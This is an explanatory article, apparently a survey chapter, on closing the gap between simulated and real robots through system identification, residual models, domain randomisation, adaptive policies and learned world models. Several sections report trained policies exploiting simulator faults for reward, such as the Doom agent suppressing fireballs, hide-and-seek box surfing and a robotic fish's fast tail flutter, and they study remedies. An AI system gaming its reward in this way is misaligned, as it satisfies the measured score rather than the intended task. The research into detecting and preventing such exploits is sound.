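On the complete robot, the fitted motor inertia at one hip was about four times the estimate from the single-motor test. The researchers think the design files understated the thigh's inertia and the search compensated by increasing the motor's. The replay still matched closely, so fitted values can produce the right motion without being physically correct. They may stop working if someone later corrects the thigh's inertia.

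*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) chooses experiments by searching for commands that produce informative motions. The classical measure of how informative a motion is, *Fisher information*, is high if a small change in a parameter would noticeably change the recording. In the shaft example, doubling all three parameters would not change the recording from the first test, so that test provides no information about their overall scale, whereas the test with the added weight does.

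### Correcting what the equations leave out

Choosing better values for friction and inertia can't make a rigid arm bend or add air turbulence to a simulator that has none. For errors of this kind, a residual model g can correct either the simulator's output or its input:

```
correct the output:   next state = f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)
correct the input:    next state = f_sim(s, a + g(s, a))
```

Here f_sim is the original simulator, s is the state and a is the action. An output correction can represent almost any error, including effects that no motor command could produce, such as the push of a sideways gust. But because it acts after the physics engine has finished, it can also produce impossible states, such as a foot below the floor. An input correction changes only the command, so it can't reproduce effects like the gust, but the simulator still enforces its own laws of motion and contact.

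*ASAP* (2025) uses an input correction for humanoid robots. It replays recorded actions in simulation and uses reinforcement learning to train a network to adjust them until the simulated body follows the real one. The reward penalizes large adjustments.

A third option is to replace the simulator's motor model with a learned one. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this for an earlier ANYmal, whose motors drive the joints through springs. They trained a small network to predict a joint's torque from its speed and its distance from the commanded angle, both taken at the current moment and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds.

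The training data took less than four minutes to collect. ANYmal moved its feet up and down at various speeds, repeatedly touching the ground, while the researchers pushed it by hand. Its twelve identical motors, each read 400 times a second, gave more than a million examples. The robot has torque sensors in its joints, so the network could learn from measured torques.

Hwangbo and colleagues compared the learned motor model with an ideal motor and with a conventional model they had tuned for more than a week. Policies trained with either alternative fell before completing a step. The policy trained with the learned model followed commands for five minutes without a failure, and another policy trained with it ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record. The training procedure was otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that the motor model limited transfer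 on this robot.

Bjelonic and colleagues later got similar walking on a newer ANYmal with their 49 fitted numbers and no torque sensors, so the earlier result doesn't show that the actuator model had to be a neural network. The third policy in their comparison, which used the manufacturer's current actuator network, also walked at about 0.85 metres per second.

### Fifty seconds of drone racing

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) corrected both the physics and the sensing in their simulator. Their drone, Swift, raced through seven gates using only its onboard camera and motion sensor. The simulator already included the drone's motor controller and the drop in battery voltage under load, but it didn't fully capture the air forces at racing speed. Motion blur also caused errors in the drone's estimate of its position.

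The researchers first trained a policy in simulation and used it to fly a drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. Cameras around the track recorded the drone's true position. They then compared the measured accelerations with the simulator's predictions. To correct a simulated state, they averaged the errors from the five most similar moments in the flight data.

The position errors varied more from flight to flight, so a single average could not represent them. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible error patterns, each changing gradually along the flight as real drift does. After an initial 100 million training steps, they trained the policy for another 20 million in the corrected simulator.

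Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest race time by half a second. It also had advantages unrelated to the simulator, including a much shorter reaction time than the pilots.

A separate comparison in simulation gives better evidence about the corrections. Three alternatives, including a policy trained on randomly varied physics, failed to complete a lap once the test included realistic air forces or position errors. Swift's policy completed the track in every setting. The alternatives improved when Kaufmann and colleagues gave them the same model of position errors, but none finished reliably. The test probably favoured Swift's policy, because the errors in the test came from the model used to train it.

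### Motor corrections without torque sensors

Hwangbo and colleagues used measured joint torques as training targets, but most robots can't measure the torque at their joints. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) learned a motor correction from joint angles instead. Their robot was a quadruped with an arm on its back, and they wanted it to throw, lift and pull as hard as it could.

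One method set the simulator to a recorded state, replayed the recorded torques for 20 seconds, and used a network to add a correction to each torque. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping the simulated joint angles close to the real ones. Its only input was the recent errors of the joint it was correcting, which made it harder for the network to memorise particular movements of the whole arm.

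In tests with the arm bolted down, policies trained with this correction had a smaller gap between simulated and real throwing distance than those trained with standard alternatives, and they threw farther. Throwing for distance is a demanding test because the reward doesn't restrict how the arm moves, so a policy has more freedom to exploit errors in the simulated motors than one that has to copy a reference motion.

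The method is harder to use when the robot is standing on the ground. A simulated foot usually has to overlap the floor slightly before the floor pushes back, so copying the foot's real height into the simulator can give the wrong force. In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate that raising their simulated humanoid by two millimetres would cut the supporting force by about half. If the replay starts with that error, the network learns to correct for the bad starting position instead of the motor.

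They therefore trained another network to estimate the right overlap from the robot's recent joint movements and motion-sensor readings. With the feet in place, 6.5 minutes of walking data were enough to train the motor correction. The humanoid, a Unitree G1, then learned several tasks in the corrected simulator:

| Task on the real robot | Without the motor correction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Running at up to 2.5 m/s | Matched the commanded speed | Similar speed with 20% less torque |
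| Running at a commanded 3 m/s | Motors overheated within seconds | Ran at 3.13 m/s |
| Pulling down with a set force | Baseline | 43% less error |
| Jumping as high as possible | Failed on landing | Landed, even when pushed |

These are some of the strongest recent results for residual models, partly because the robot only walked during data collection. The correction also reduced the error in predicted total torque by 69% on data from running, which was not used to train the network.

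Only the policies without the correction trained on randomly varied robot parameters. Fey and colleagues note that such variation can make policies cautious, so some of the 20% saving may have come from removing the variation rather than from adding the correction.

The jumping result suggests an exploit. Both versions could copy a reference jump on the robot, but after further training for height, the uncorrected version failed on landing. This would be expected if it had started to rely on forces the real motors couldn't produce. Fey and colleagues call the failure "consistent with" exploitation, but an ordinary error that matters only in high jumps could also explain it.

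The G1 results also raise doubts about whether data recorded with the robot suspended in the air is enough. Bjelonic and colleagues found it sufficient for walking, running and climbing stairs. Fey and colleagues argue that it doesn't capture how motor friction changes under load, which matters for pressing, jumping and landing. The teams used different robots and tasks, so both could be right. For a delivery robot that only needs to walk, 20 seconds of such data may be enough.

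### Building a scene from scans and video

A robot that handles objects also needs an accurate model of its surroundings. A program can reconstruct the shape of a kitchen from photographs taken at several positions, because a nearby cup shifts more between two pictures than the wall behind it. Related methods generate realistic views from positions where no photograph was taken. Newer networks can produce a complete 3D shape from one photograph, but the hidden side is an estimate based on similar objects in their training data.

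The physical properties are harder because many of them don't appear in an image. A full carton of milk looks the same as an empty one. Motion reveals more, but the choice of motion matters, as it did for the shaft. Suppose a video shows a box sliding across a table at 1 metre per second and stopping in 0.2 seconds. Friction slows a sliding object at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so

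```
μ = (1 / 0.2) / 9.81 ≈ 0.51
```

The box's mass cancels out of this calculation, so it cannot be determined from any video of the box sliding freely. A robot could measure it by pushing the box with a known force. If a push of 10 newtons accelerates the box at 5 metres per second squared, half the force overcomes friction and the other half accelerates the box, so the mass is 1 kilogram.

Joints can be similarly hard to infer from images. A photograph of a closed cupboard doesn't show whether the door swings or slides, or whether it is locked. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a joint is particularly hard to identify if nothing moves it during the recording. A video of someone opening only the top drawer doesn't show how the other drawers move, so their joints must be guessed.

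World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes the most ambitious claims for this approach. In July 2026 the company took over SceniX, which builds simulations from recordings of real robots, objects and tasks. World Labs claims that robots trained entirely in these simulations learned complex manipulation tasks and then worked reliably for hours, and that simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on the real robots. In one demonstration, a real two-armed robot and its simulated copy pack a box using the same sequence of actions, with closely matching results.

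These are World Labs' claims about its own product. The box-packing demonstration is a replay test, so it supports the simulation's accuracy only for the replayed actions, and a trained policy may choose others. The company says the policies used no real training data, but it builds the simulations partly from demonstrations of the real task, so real data still shapes what the policies learn. It also acknowledges that an object's shape, weight and friction may be uncertain, and that cables and packaging bend in ways simple models don't capture.

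Kadian and colleagues independently tested a simpler case, navigation in a scanned room. Success rates in the scan predicted those on the real robot well only after the researchers stopped the simulated robot from sliding along walls. The robot only had to avoid obstacles, so the result doesn't test whether a reconstructed box has the right weight or friction.

### Where a fit stops working

A fitted model is most reliable for motions like those in its data. Hwangbo and colleagues measured this by testing their motor model on data collected in the same way as its training data, and then on motions produced by the trained policies:

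| Average torque error | Data like the training data | Trained policies' motions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal motor | 3.55 N m | 5.74 N m |
| Learned motor model | 0.740 N m | 0.966 N m |

The learned model's error rose by 31% on the policies' motions. The ideal motor model's error rose by 62%, so these motions were probably harder for any model to predict, and the learned model was still far more accurate. A more serious problem appeared when the recordings covered too few frequencies, which made the simulated robot oscillate unnaturally even during training.

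The drone's corrections were more specialised, because Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately fitted the air forces to the track they were going to race on, much as the human pilots practised there for a week. If the drone flies a different course, the program will still average the five most similar moments in the data, even though they may not be very similar.

The machine also changes after the recording, as its parts wear and warm up. Bjelonic and colleagues list temperature and ageing among the limits of their method, and suggest adjusting the fitted inertia and damping while the robot runs.

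Some policies keep working after the robot changes considerably. Those trained by Hwangbo and colleagues worked for more than three months on a heavily used robot, including after the team added about two kilograms and fitted a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. Training with randomly varied masses may have helped.

*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) changes the robot instead of refitting the simulator. A controller makes each real motor respond like a chosen simulated one, so a policy can still work with a replacement motor. The method worked in demonstrations on an arm, a wheeled-legged robot and a walking humanoid. The simulated motor must stay within the real one's limits, because the controller can't increase the torque a motor is able to deliver.

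A closely fitted simulator can also retain an exploit if the data doesn't cover the conditions in which the exploit occurs. Bjelonic and colleagues trained ANYmal to run in their fitted simulator, where it reached about 4 metres per second. The real robot peaked near 3 because its battery couldn't supply more than 32 amps, a limit the simulator lacked. The simulator had been fitted to recordings of legs swinging in the air, which takes far less current than propelling a 50-kilogram robot, so fitting those recordings more closely would not have revealed the missing limit.

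Two links of Fey and colleagues' throwing arm broke under the loads of fast movements during development, and the team had to reinforce them. A simulator that models the links as rigid bodies won't reproduce this failure, even if it models the motors accurately.

One remedy is to record the newly trained policy on the robot, fit the simulator again and continue training. Kaufmann and colleagues tried a second round with Swift and found a negligible improvement. The first recordings already came from a policy racing on the same track, so the second set contained little new information. A second recording would help more if a robot had learned to jump in a simulator fitted to walking data, but the robot would have to make its first jump with a policy trained without any jumping data.

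## Training policies to tolerate simulator error

Even a carefully fitted simulator contains errors that engineers haven't found or can't practically correct. They can prepare a policy for these errors by training it in many slightly different simulators, so that it can't depend on the details of any one. They can also restrict the policy to motions that the simulator predicts well.

### Domain randomisation

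*Domain randomisation* means training across many versions of the simulator with randomly varied parameters. For a walking robot, it could work as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a range for each uncertain parameter, such as 0.4 to 0.8 for the floor's friction coefficient and 0 to 20 milliseconds for the delay.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value from each range and sets up the simulator with those values.
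3. The policy controls the robot for the whole episode without receiving the values.
4. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm updates the policy to raise its average return across all of them.

The objective is

```
maximise over π:   E[ J(π, ξ) ]   with ξ drawn from ν
```

where ν is the distribution the engineer chose and J(π, ξ), as before, is the expected return of policy π with parameter values ξ. Training uses a finite number of draws, so the simulation optimisation bias makes the average it reports somewhat too high.

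Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, note that engineers usually build and calibrate the best simulator they can before they randomise it. Otherwise the randomised parameter ranges may not include the real machine's values. Domain randomisation therefore supplements system identification.

In a well-known early example from 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate an object with its fingers. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI trained it entirely in simulation, drawing friction and joint damping from continuous ranges and varying the object's appearance. The policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so it could adjust to whichever simulator it was in. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI trained a hand to solve a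 Rubik's Cube in 2019, it replaced the fixed ranges with a distribution that changed during training.

### The cost of wide ranges

Wide ranges are more likely to include the real machine, but they can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a robot runs around a bend with a radius of one metre. Friction has to supply the sideways force, so the highest speed it can reach without slipping is

```
v = √( μ g r )
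```

where μ is the friction coefficient, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the radius. On the real floor, μ is 0.6 and the limit is 2.4 metres per second. If training draws μ from 0.2 to 1.0, a policy that can't sense friction and loses heavily for falling will take the bend at about 1.4 metres per second, the limit on the most slippery floor. A range from 0.5 to 0.7 would allow 2.2.

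The same trade-off appears in real drone flights. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) compared policies trained with different amounts of randomisation on two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch, at up to 10 metres per second. Some randomisation helped the policies cope with the reality gap, but too much made the drones slower. A single policy trained to fly both drones did slightly worse than policies tuned for one of them, though it transferred better between the two.

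Too much randomisation can also stop a policy from working at all. Iannotta and colleagues cite work by Matas and others on handling soft objects, in which varying the camera's position in simulation helped transfer, but too much variation hindered transfer.

### Training against an adversary

Training a policy to maximize its average score across simulators can produce one that fails completely in some of them. A policy that scores 100 in nine simulators and 0 in the tenth averages 90, so training selects it over one that scores 85 in all ten. If the real machine resembles the tenth simulator, the policy with the higher average is useless. One response, used in the EPOpt method, is to train mainly on the simulators in which the policy does worst.

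Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, go further by training a second policy, the adversary, to make the first one fail. Their reasoning is that errors in a simulator act much like extra forces on the robot. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the feet feel an additional backward force. The adversary therefore applies forces at points the designer has chosen, such as both feet of a walking robot, and receives the negative of the robot's reward:

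```
maximise over μ, minimise over ν:   E[ Σ r(s, a¹, a²) ]
```

Here μ is the robot's policy, which chooses action a¹, and ν is the adversary's policy, which chooses a². (These letters have different meanings in the earlier formulas.) Training improves the robot's policy for a number of updates while the adversary stays fixed, then improves the adversary while the robot's policy stays fixed, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the robot could learn to resist only that adversary's particular pushes.

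The designer still has to choose how much force the adversary can apply. If the limit is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training, and if it is too high, the robot can never do its task and learns nothing.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks. In four of them, adversarial training gave a higher average return than ordinary training, even in tests without the adversary. In the fifth, an easy balancing task, the results were similar. These experiments took place entirely in simulation, so they are evidence of more reliable training but not of better transfer to a physical machine. An adversary that only applies forces at the feet also gives the policy no practice with some kinds of error, such as late sensor readings.

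### Policies that adapt to the machine

A policy can behave differently in different simulators. In the earlier example of slippery and rough floors, the cautious gait and the fast gait each averaged 80 because each suited only one kind of floor. A policy that could identify the kind of floor from its first few steps and then use the right gait would average nearly 100.

To do this, the policy needs some record of recent experience, since a single observation of the robot's posture may reveal nothing about friction. A recurrent network can store this information itself. Another option is to train a separate network, the context estimator, which takes recent transitions and summarises the current dynamics in a short list of numbers:

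```
ĉ = φ( recent transitions (s, a, s′) )
action = π( s, ĉ )
```

A transition consists of a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. The list ĉ is the context, φ is the estimator and π is the policy.

Iannotta and colleagues compared three ways to train the estimator. It can learn to output the true parameters, such as mass and friction, which are available in simulation. It can learn a summary that helps another network predict the next state. Or it can learn whatever summary most improves the policy's return.

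The robot had to push a box across a table to within 3 centimetres of a target. During training, the box's mass ranged from 0.1 to 1 kilogram, and its friction against the table and the pushing tool also varied. A harder version moved the box's centre of mass by up to 4 centimetres. In the real tests, the researchers made five attempts with each combination of three table surfaces and four boxes filled with different materials. They trained every type of policy three times, which gave 180 real attempts for each figure below.

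| Policy | Real success, mass and friction varied | Real success, centre of mass also varied |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain randomisation | 69% | 32% |
| Estimator trained on true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Estimator trained to predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Estimator trained on the policy's return | 78% | 31% |

Iannotta and colleagues conclude that context consistently helps, but in the harder task only one of the three methods clearly raised the average success rate. The average for the method trained on return is misleading because one of its three training runs failed even in simulation. The method's best run succeeded in 63% of real attempts, the highest rate of any policy. With only three runs per method, it is hard to say which method an engineer should choose.

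The best-performing estimator, which was trained to predict the next state, also did little to reduce the drop in success from simulation to reality. In the easier task, success fell by 24 percentage points with ordinary randomisation and by 21 with the estimator. In the harder task, it fell by 36 and 30 points respectively. Most of the estimator's advantage on the real robot was therefore already present in simulation. The remaining drop may come from errors that the varied parameters don't describe, which the estimator couldn't learn to handle in training.

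Adapting also takes time. In a separate test with a simulated pendulum, estimators that used 10 transitions generally did slightly better than those that used 30. The researchers suggest that when more data must be collected first, the policy has to take its first, sometimes critical, actions with a poor estimate.

The drone project also tried online adaptation and got no improvement. *One Net to Rule Them All* suggests that the cause may have been training time, tuning or how the network represented the parameters. Neither project compared an explicit estimator with a recurrent policy like the one OpenAI used for its robot hand, so it remains unclear whether a separate estimator is worth adding.

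### When randomisation is guaranteed to work

Chen and colleagues prove that domain randomisation can succeed without any real training data, given certain assumptions. They measure how far the trained policy falls short of the best policy for the real machine, π*:

```
shortfall(π) = J_real(π*) − J_real(π)
```

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in reality. The performance gap is how far the policy falls short of the best the robot could do. An overcautious policy may score the same in simulation and reality yet still have a large performance gap.

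The theorem assumes that the real machine exactly matches one of M simulators, which training samples equally often. It also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, if it acts suitably. Finally, the policy must remember its whole history and have the best possible average return over the M simulators. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts H steps, then

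```
shortfall  ≤  constant × D √( M³ H log(MH) )
```

The worst possible shortfall is H, the number of steps in an episode. The bound grows roughly with the square root of H, so making the episode four times as long roughly halves the bound on the shortfall per step. If every pair of simulators also differs noticeably in at least one situation, the bound grows much more slowly, as a power of log H, because a policy can visit those situations early, identify its simulator, and act accordingly.

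The main step in the proof is short. Suppose some policy, perhaps one that first tests its surroundings and then acts on what it has learned, falls short by at most C in every simulator. The policy from domain randomisation has at least as high an average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C. No shortfall can be negative, so across M simulators they add up to at most MC. In the worst case all of that occurs in the one simulator that matches reality:

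```
shortfall in reality  ≤  M × C
```

With continuous ranges, the chance of drawing the real values exactly is zero, so Chen and colleagues replace M with 1 divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real machine. They also assume that the policy's return changes smoothly near the real values. Doubling the width of ten independent, uniform ranges divides that probability by 2¹⁰, so this factor in the bound grows 1,024-fold. Real policies may do much better than the bound, but it gives another reason not to widen every range just to be safe.

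*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same measure of shortfall to study a method that fits the distribution to data already recorded from the real system.

Real robots often violate the assumptions. A robot that breaks a leg while testing the floor can't return to its earlier state, and Chen and colleagues show that without the assumption about D, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H. The requirement that one simulator match the real machine is even harder to meet, because randomising an equation's parameters doesn't add effects that the equation leaves out.

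### Exploits that survive randomisation

The warehouse robot's fling from under the shelf shows how an exploit can survive randomisation. Suppose that walking normally scores 100 in every simulator, while the fling scores 150 where it works and 20 where it doesn't. If it works in a fraction p of the simulators, its average score is

```
20 + 130 p
```

If the fling works in every simulator (p = 1), it averages 150 and training will favour it, however widely the engineer varies the floor's friction or the robot's mass. If the engineer also varies the speed at which the simulator separates overlapping objects, so that the fling works in only half the simulators, its average drops to 85, which is lower than the average for walking. Walking has the higher average whenever p is below about 62%.

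Randomisation can remove an exploit only if it varies the fault that makes the exploit possible. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents still learned box surfing in randomised arenas because the randomisation left the underlying fault unchanged. Training against an adversary doesn't solve the problem either, unless the forces the adversary can apply happen to disrupt the exploit.

An adaptive policy could try the fling, notice whether it worked, and walk if it didn't. This policy would score well in both kinds of simulator, but on the real robot it would jam a foot under a shelf before switching to walking.

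### The robotic fish

Some faults are hard to randomise because they come from the form of the equations rather than from any parameter. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, encountered one while training a soft robotic fish. One motor pulls two tendons that bend the fish's plastic tail from side to side. Simulating the water in detail would have been too slow for reinforcement learning, so they used a simple fluid model in MuJoCo.

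Real fish get thrust from swirling water that their earlier movements set in motion. The simple model has no memory of the water's motion, and calculates the force only from the body's speed at that instant. For a tail that swings with amplitude A at frequency f, the peak speed and thrust are

```
v = A × 2πf
thrust ∝ v²
```

A swing of 30 degrees once a second and a swing of 3 degrees ten times a second both reach a peak speed of about 188 degrees per second, so the simulator computes the same thrust for both. In real water, the two motions could have very different effects.

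When the policy commanded the motor's angle directly, it learned to flutter the tail in small, fast strokes. A limit on the motor's speed didn't prevent this, because the policy could make the strokes smaller and faster while staying under the limit. A filter that weakened rapid commands worked while the simulated fish swam forwards but less well when it swam in reverse.

Randomisation couldn't have distinguished the strokes either. Training varied the fluid coefficients by up to 20%, but the force in every version still depended only on the current speed.

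Maloney and colleagues therefore had the policy adjust six parameters of a *trajectory generator*, a small program that produces a smooth, repeating tail stroke, instead of setting the motor's angle 50 times a second. The parameters control the stroke's frequency, turning bias and shape. The generator limits the frequency, so the robot can swim faster only by making larger strokes. They based the limit on the swimming data they had used to fit the fluid model; these data covered frequencies from 1 to 4 Hz.

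To check whether the policies stayed in that range, they measured how much of the tail's motion, in terms of squared speed, came from frequencies below 4 Hz:

| Motion | Share below 4 Hz |
|---|---|
| Real swimming used to fit the fluid model | 92% |
| Policy with the generator, in simulation | 97% |
| Policy commanding the motor directly, in simulation | 44% |
| Policy with the generator, on the real fish | At least 62% |

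The figure on the real fish is lower partly because the researchers mistakenly set the frequency limit to 6 Hz on the fish but 4 Hz in training, which made every commanded frequency one and a half times too high. They could not explain all of the difference. The generator's stroke also includes a component at twice the main frequency, so even the intended limit didn't keep the motion entirely within the fitted range.

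The policy with the generator controlled the fish in an outdoor pool without further training. The fish came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 targets in undisturbed runs, and of 5 of 8 targets in runs where the researchers pushed it, stirred the water or released it with an unhelpful initial motion. Within 20 centimetres, the counts were 13 of 22 and 7 of 8. The researchers placed the targets by hand, so the higher rate with disturbances doesn't mean that disturbances helped.

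The fish missed all four targets 90 to 120 degrees to its side, although training had included that range. Maloney and colleagues attribute the misses to the fish's wide turning circle, which a less constrained policy might have tightened. The fish did reach two targets almost directly behind it, outside the training range, by making a wide U-turn.

These results show that a policy can transfer from a crude fluid simulator, but they don't show that the restricted actions were the reason. Maloney and colleagues never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish, so nobody knows whether its flutter would have failed in real water. The policies in the comparison were also trained with different fluid fits and motor models. The simulated motor followed commands almost perfectly, whereas the real one is weaker and slower to respond, so a better motor model might have made the flutter less rewarding.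 Maloney and colleagues say that a controlled test of both types of action on the fish, with policies trained in the same simulator, would settle the question.

A better fluid model might also have worked. The paper cites an earlier policy that learned in a detailed fluid simulation and then performed agile manoeuvres on a real robot. Training the policy took hours of simulation, and that robot had several motors with feedback from each joint.

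Restricting a policy's actions limits its performance by an amount that is difficult to measure. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) describes a hand-designed policy for capturing a ball that had four adjustable parameters and needed only 672 trials to learn. Having so few parameters made learning fast, but left no way to tell how much better a less restricted policy would have been. The design also could not be used for other tasks.

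### Learning which behaviours transfer

Maloney and colleagues knew which frequencies their fluid data covered, but engineers who don't know where a simulator is reliable can find out from a few tests on the robot. *Crossing the Reality Gap* briefly introduces a way to do this, the *transferability approach*, for controllers that an evolutionary algorithm develops in simulation. The program runs a few controllers on the robot and measures how closely each one's real behaviour matches its simulated behaviour. It then fits a *transferability function*, which predicts this match for untested controllers from a short description of their behaviour. The search favours controllers with both a high simulated score and a good predicted match.

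Suppose one gait scores 100 in simulation but resembles gaits that failed on the robot, while another scores 80 and resembles gaits that transferred well. The method can select the second gait even if nobody knows what is wrong with the simulator. It can also avoid an exploit that occurs in every version of a randomised simulator, provided that the tests on the robot include similar behaviour.

Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied the approach to a small humanoid, the DARwIn-OP, in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used it to find a collection of walking gaits in one search, instead of a single best one. The predictions depend on how the designer describes behaviour, so if two gaits have the same description but only one relies on a simulator error, the function will predict the same match for both.

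### Avoiding poorly simulated plasma

If engineers know which states a simulator gets wrong, they can design the task so that the policy avoids them. Degrave, Felici and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center did this in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot plasma away from its walls. The policy learned in simulation to command all the control coils, while the reward and termination conditions steered it away from plasma states that the simulator modelled poorly.

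If the episode ends as soon as the plasma enters a state that the simulator models poorly, the simulator's predictions beyond that point no longer matter. But this method protects only against errors the designers know about, and it can't help if the task requires the plasma to pass through such a state.

Later work has extended learned control to other tokamak tasks. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used it to prevent a disturbance that can break down the plasma's magnetic confinement. The disturbance is dangerous in itself, so the policy would have to avoid it even with a perfect simulator. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, worked on safely shutting down the plasma in the Swiss Plasma Center's tokamak. They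 learned the plasma's dynamics from data and made their predictions before running the experiments.

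## Simulators learned from recorded data

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens next, and a policy can train inside it as it would inside a physics engine. Unlike a residual model, which corrects a physics engine, a world model replaces the engine, so nobody has to write equations for the robot's motion.

### How a network becomes a simulator

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, describe a method for legged robots:

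1. Run a policy and record the observations and actions, fifty times a second.
2. Give the network 32 consecutive steps of the recording and have it predict the next one.
3. Feed that prediction back in as if it were a measurement, predict the step after it, and continue for eight steps. Adjust the network to reduce the average error over all eight.
4. Start many simulated robots from recorded states. The policy chooses each action, the network predicts the result, and the program computes the reward from the prediction.
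5. Update the policy with PPO, record new data with it, and repeat.

Researchers call the rollouts in step 4 "imagined". Li and colleagues report that policies trained this way ran on a real ANYmal D quadruped and a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training.

Step 3 matters because an error in one prediction affects all the later ones. A simpler method, *teacher forcing*, gives the network the true recorded state before every prediction, so its training inputs never contain its own errors. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh compared the two methods on recordings of a simulated ANYmal D. The error with teacher forcing was about 10% lower one step ahead, but twice as high after 100 steps and five times as high after 368. The policy is then trained on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, so an engineer who checked only the one-step error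 would choose the wrong model.

A physics engine can simulate falls once an engineer has described gravity, the robot's legs and the floor, because its equations apply in any posture. A world model has to learn how the robot falls from recorded examples, or extrapolate from other motion if there are none. The engineer therefore has to decide which policy collects the recordings, how much failed motion they include, and which commands and surfaces they cover.

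Faults in a learned simulator also have to be repaired differently. If a physics engine flings a robot off the floor, an engineer can adjust the contact settings. A world model has no such settings, so the engineer may have to record more data from situations like the one where the fault occurred and retrain the model.

Mistakes in handling the data can also distort the results. Singh found that the test code released with the ANYmal model fed it each joint command one step late, which raised the model's measured one-step error by 55%.

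### The Doom agent

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) showed early on that a policy can learn inside a world model and can also exploit one. In the task, taken from the video game *Doom*, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a second, the world model, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The world model kept a *hidden state*, a running memory of the episode so far. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small policy entirely inside the world model.

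In early experiments, the policy exploited a loophole that the real game does not have. It learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some episodes, and it could make a fireball disappear by moving when one began to form.

The policy probably found this exploit more easily because it received as input the hidden state that the world model used to calculate the next frame. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of just the screen. The policy could learn which movements led to a hidden state that produced no fireballs. In the real game, the world model still ran alongside and gave the policy its hidden state, but that state no longer determined what the monsters did.

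To make the exploit harder, the researchers added randomness. The world model assigned probabilities to different next frames, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't, and the program drew one at random. A setting called *temperature* controlled how random the draw was. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 episodes of the game:

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the game |
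|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the simulator never fired, whatever the policy did. The policy could score almost the maximum there without learning to dodge, and in the actual game it did slightly worse than random play. It benefited from this fault in the simulator without having to search for it.

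At higher temperatures the monsters did fire, and the randomness made it harder for the policy to stop them. At a temperature of 1.15, the world model was harder than the game, so the policy scored better in the game. At 1.30, the extra difficulty lowered the policy's scores in both.

Ha and Schmidhuber could easily compare temperatures by running the game, but the same comparison on a robot would need hardware trials. They also expected random play to provide too little data for harder tasks, since a player may need to learn some skill before reaching parts of the world. They proposed alternating between training the policy and using it to record new data.

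### Penalising uncertain predictions

Raising the temperature makes all predictions more random, including those the model gets right. A more selective method lowers the reward only where the model is likely to be wrong. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, gave their network five output parts, each of which makes its own prediction. The five should agree on situations that are common in the recordings and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The policy then trains on

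```
penalised reward = reward − λ × disagreement
```

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a policy can exploit an error in the model, walk normally or stand still, with these average results per step:

| Behaviour | Reward | Disagreement | Penalised, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1.5 | 0.9 | **1.05** | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Walk | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | **0.8** | 0.6 |
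| Stand still | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.7** |

Walking has the highest penalised reward only at λ = 1. A smaller penalty favours the exploit, and a larger one favours standing still.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with ANYmal. At λ = 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards inside the model, but outside it the robot often collided or failed to walk. At λ = 2 or more, it often stood in place or barely moved. At λ = 1, it learned to walk. They warn that the best value may differ from task to task.

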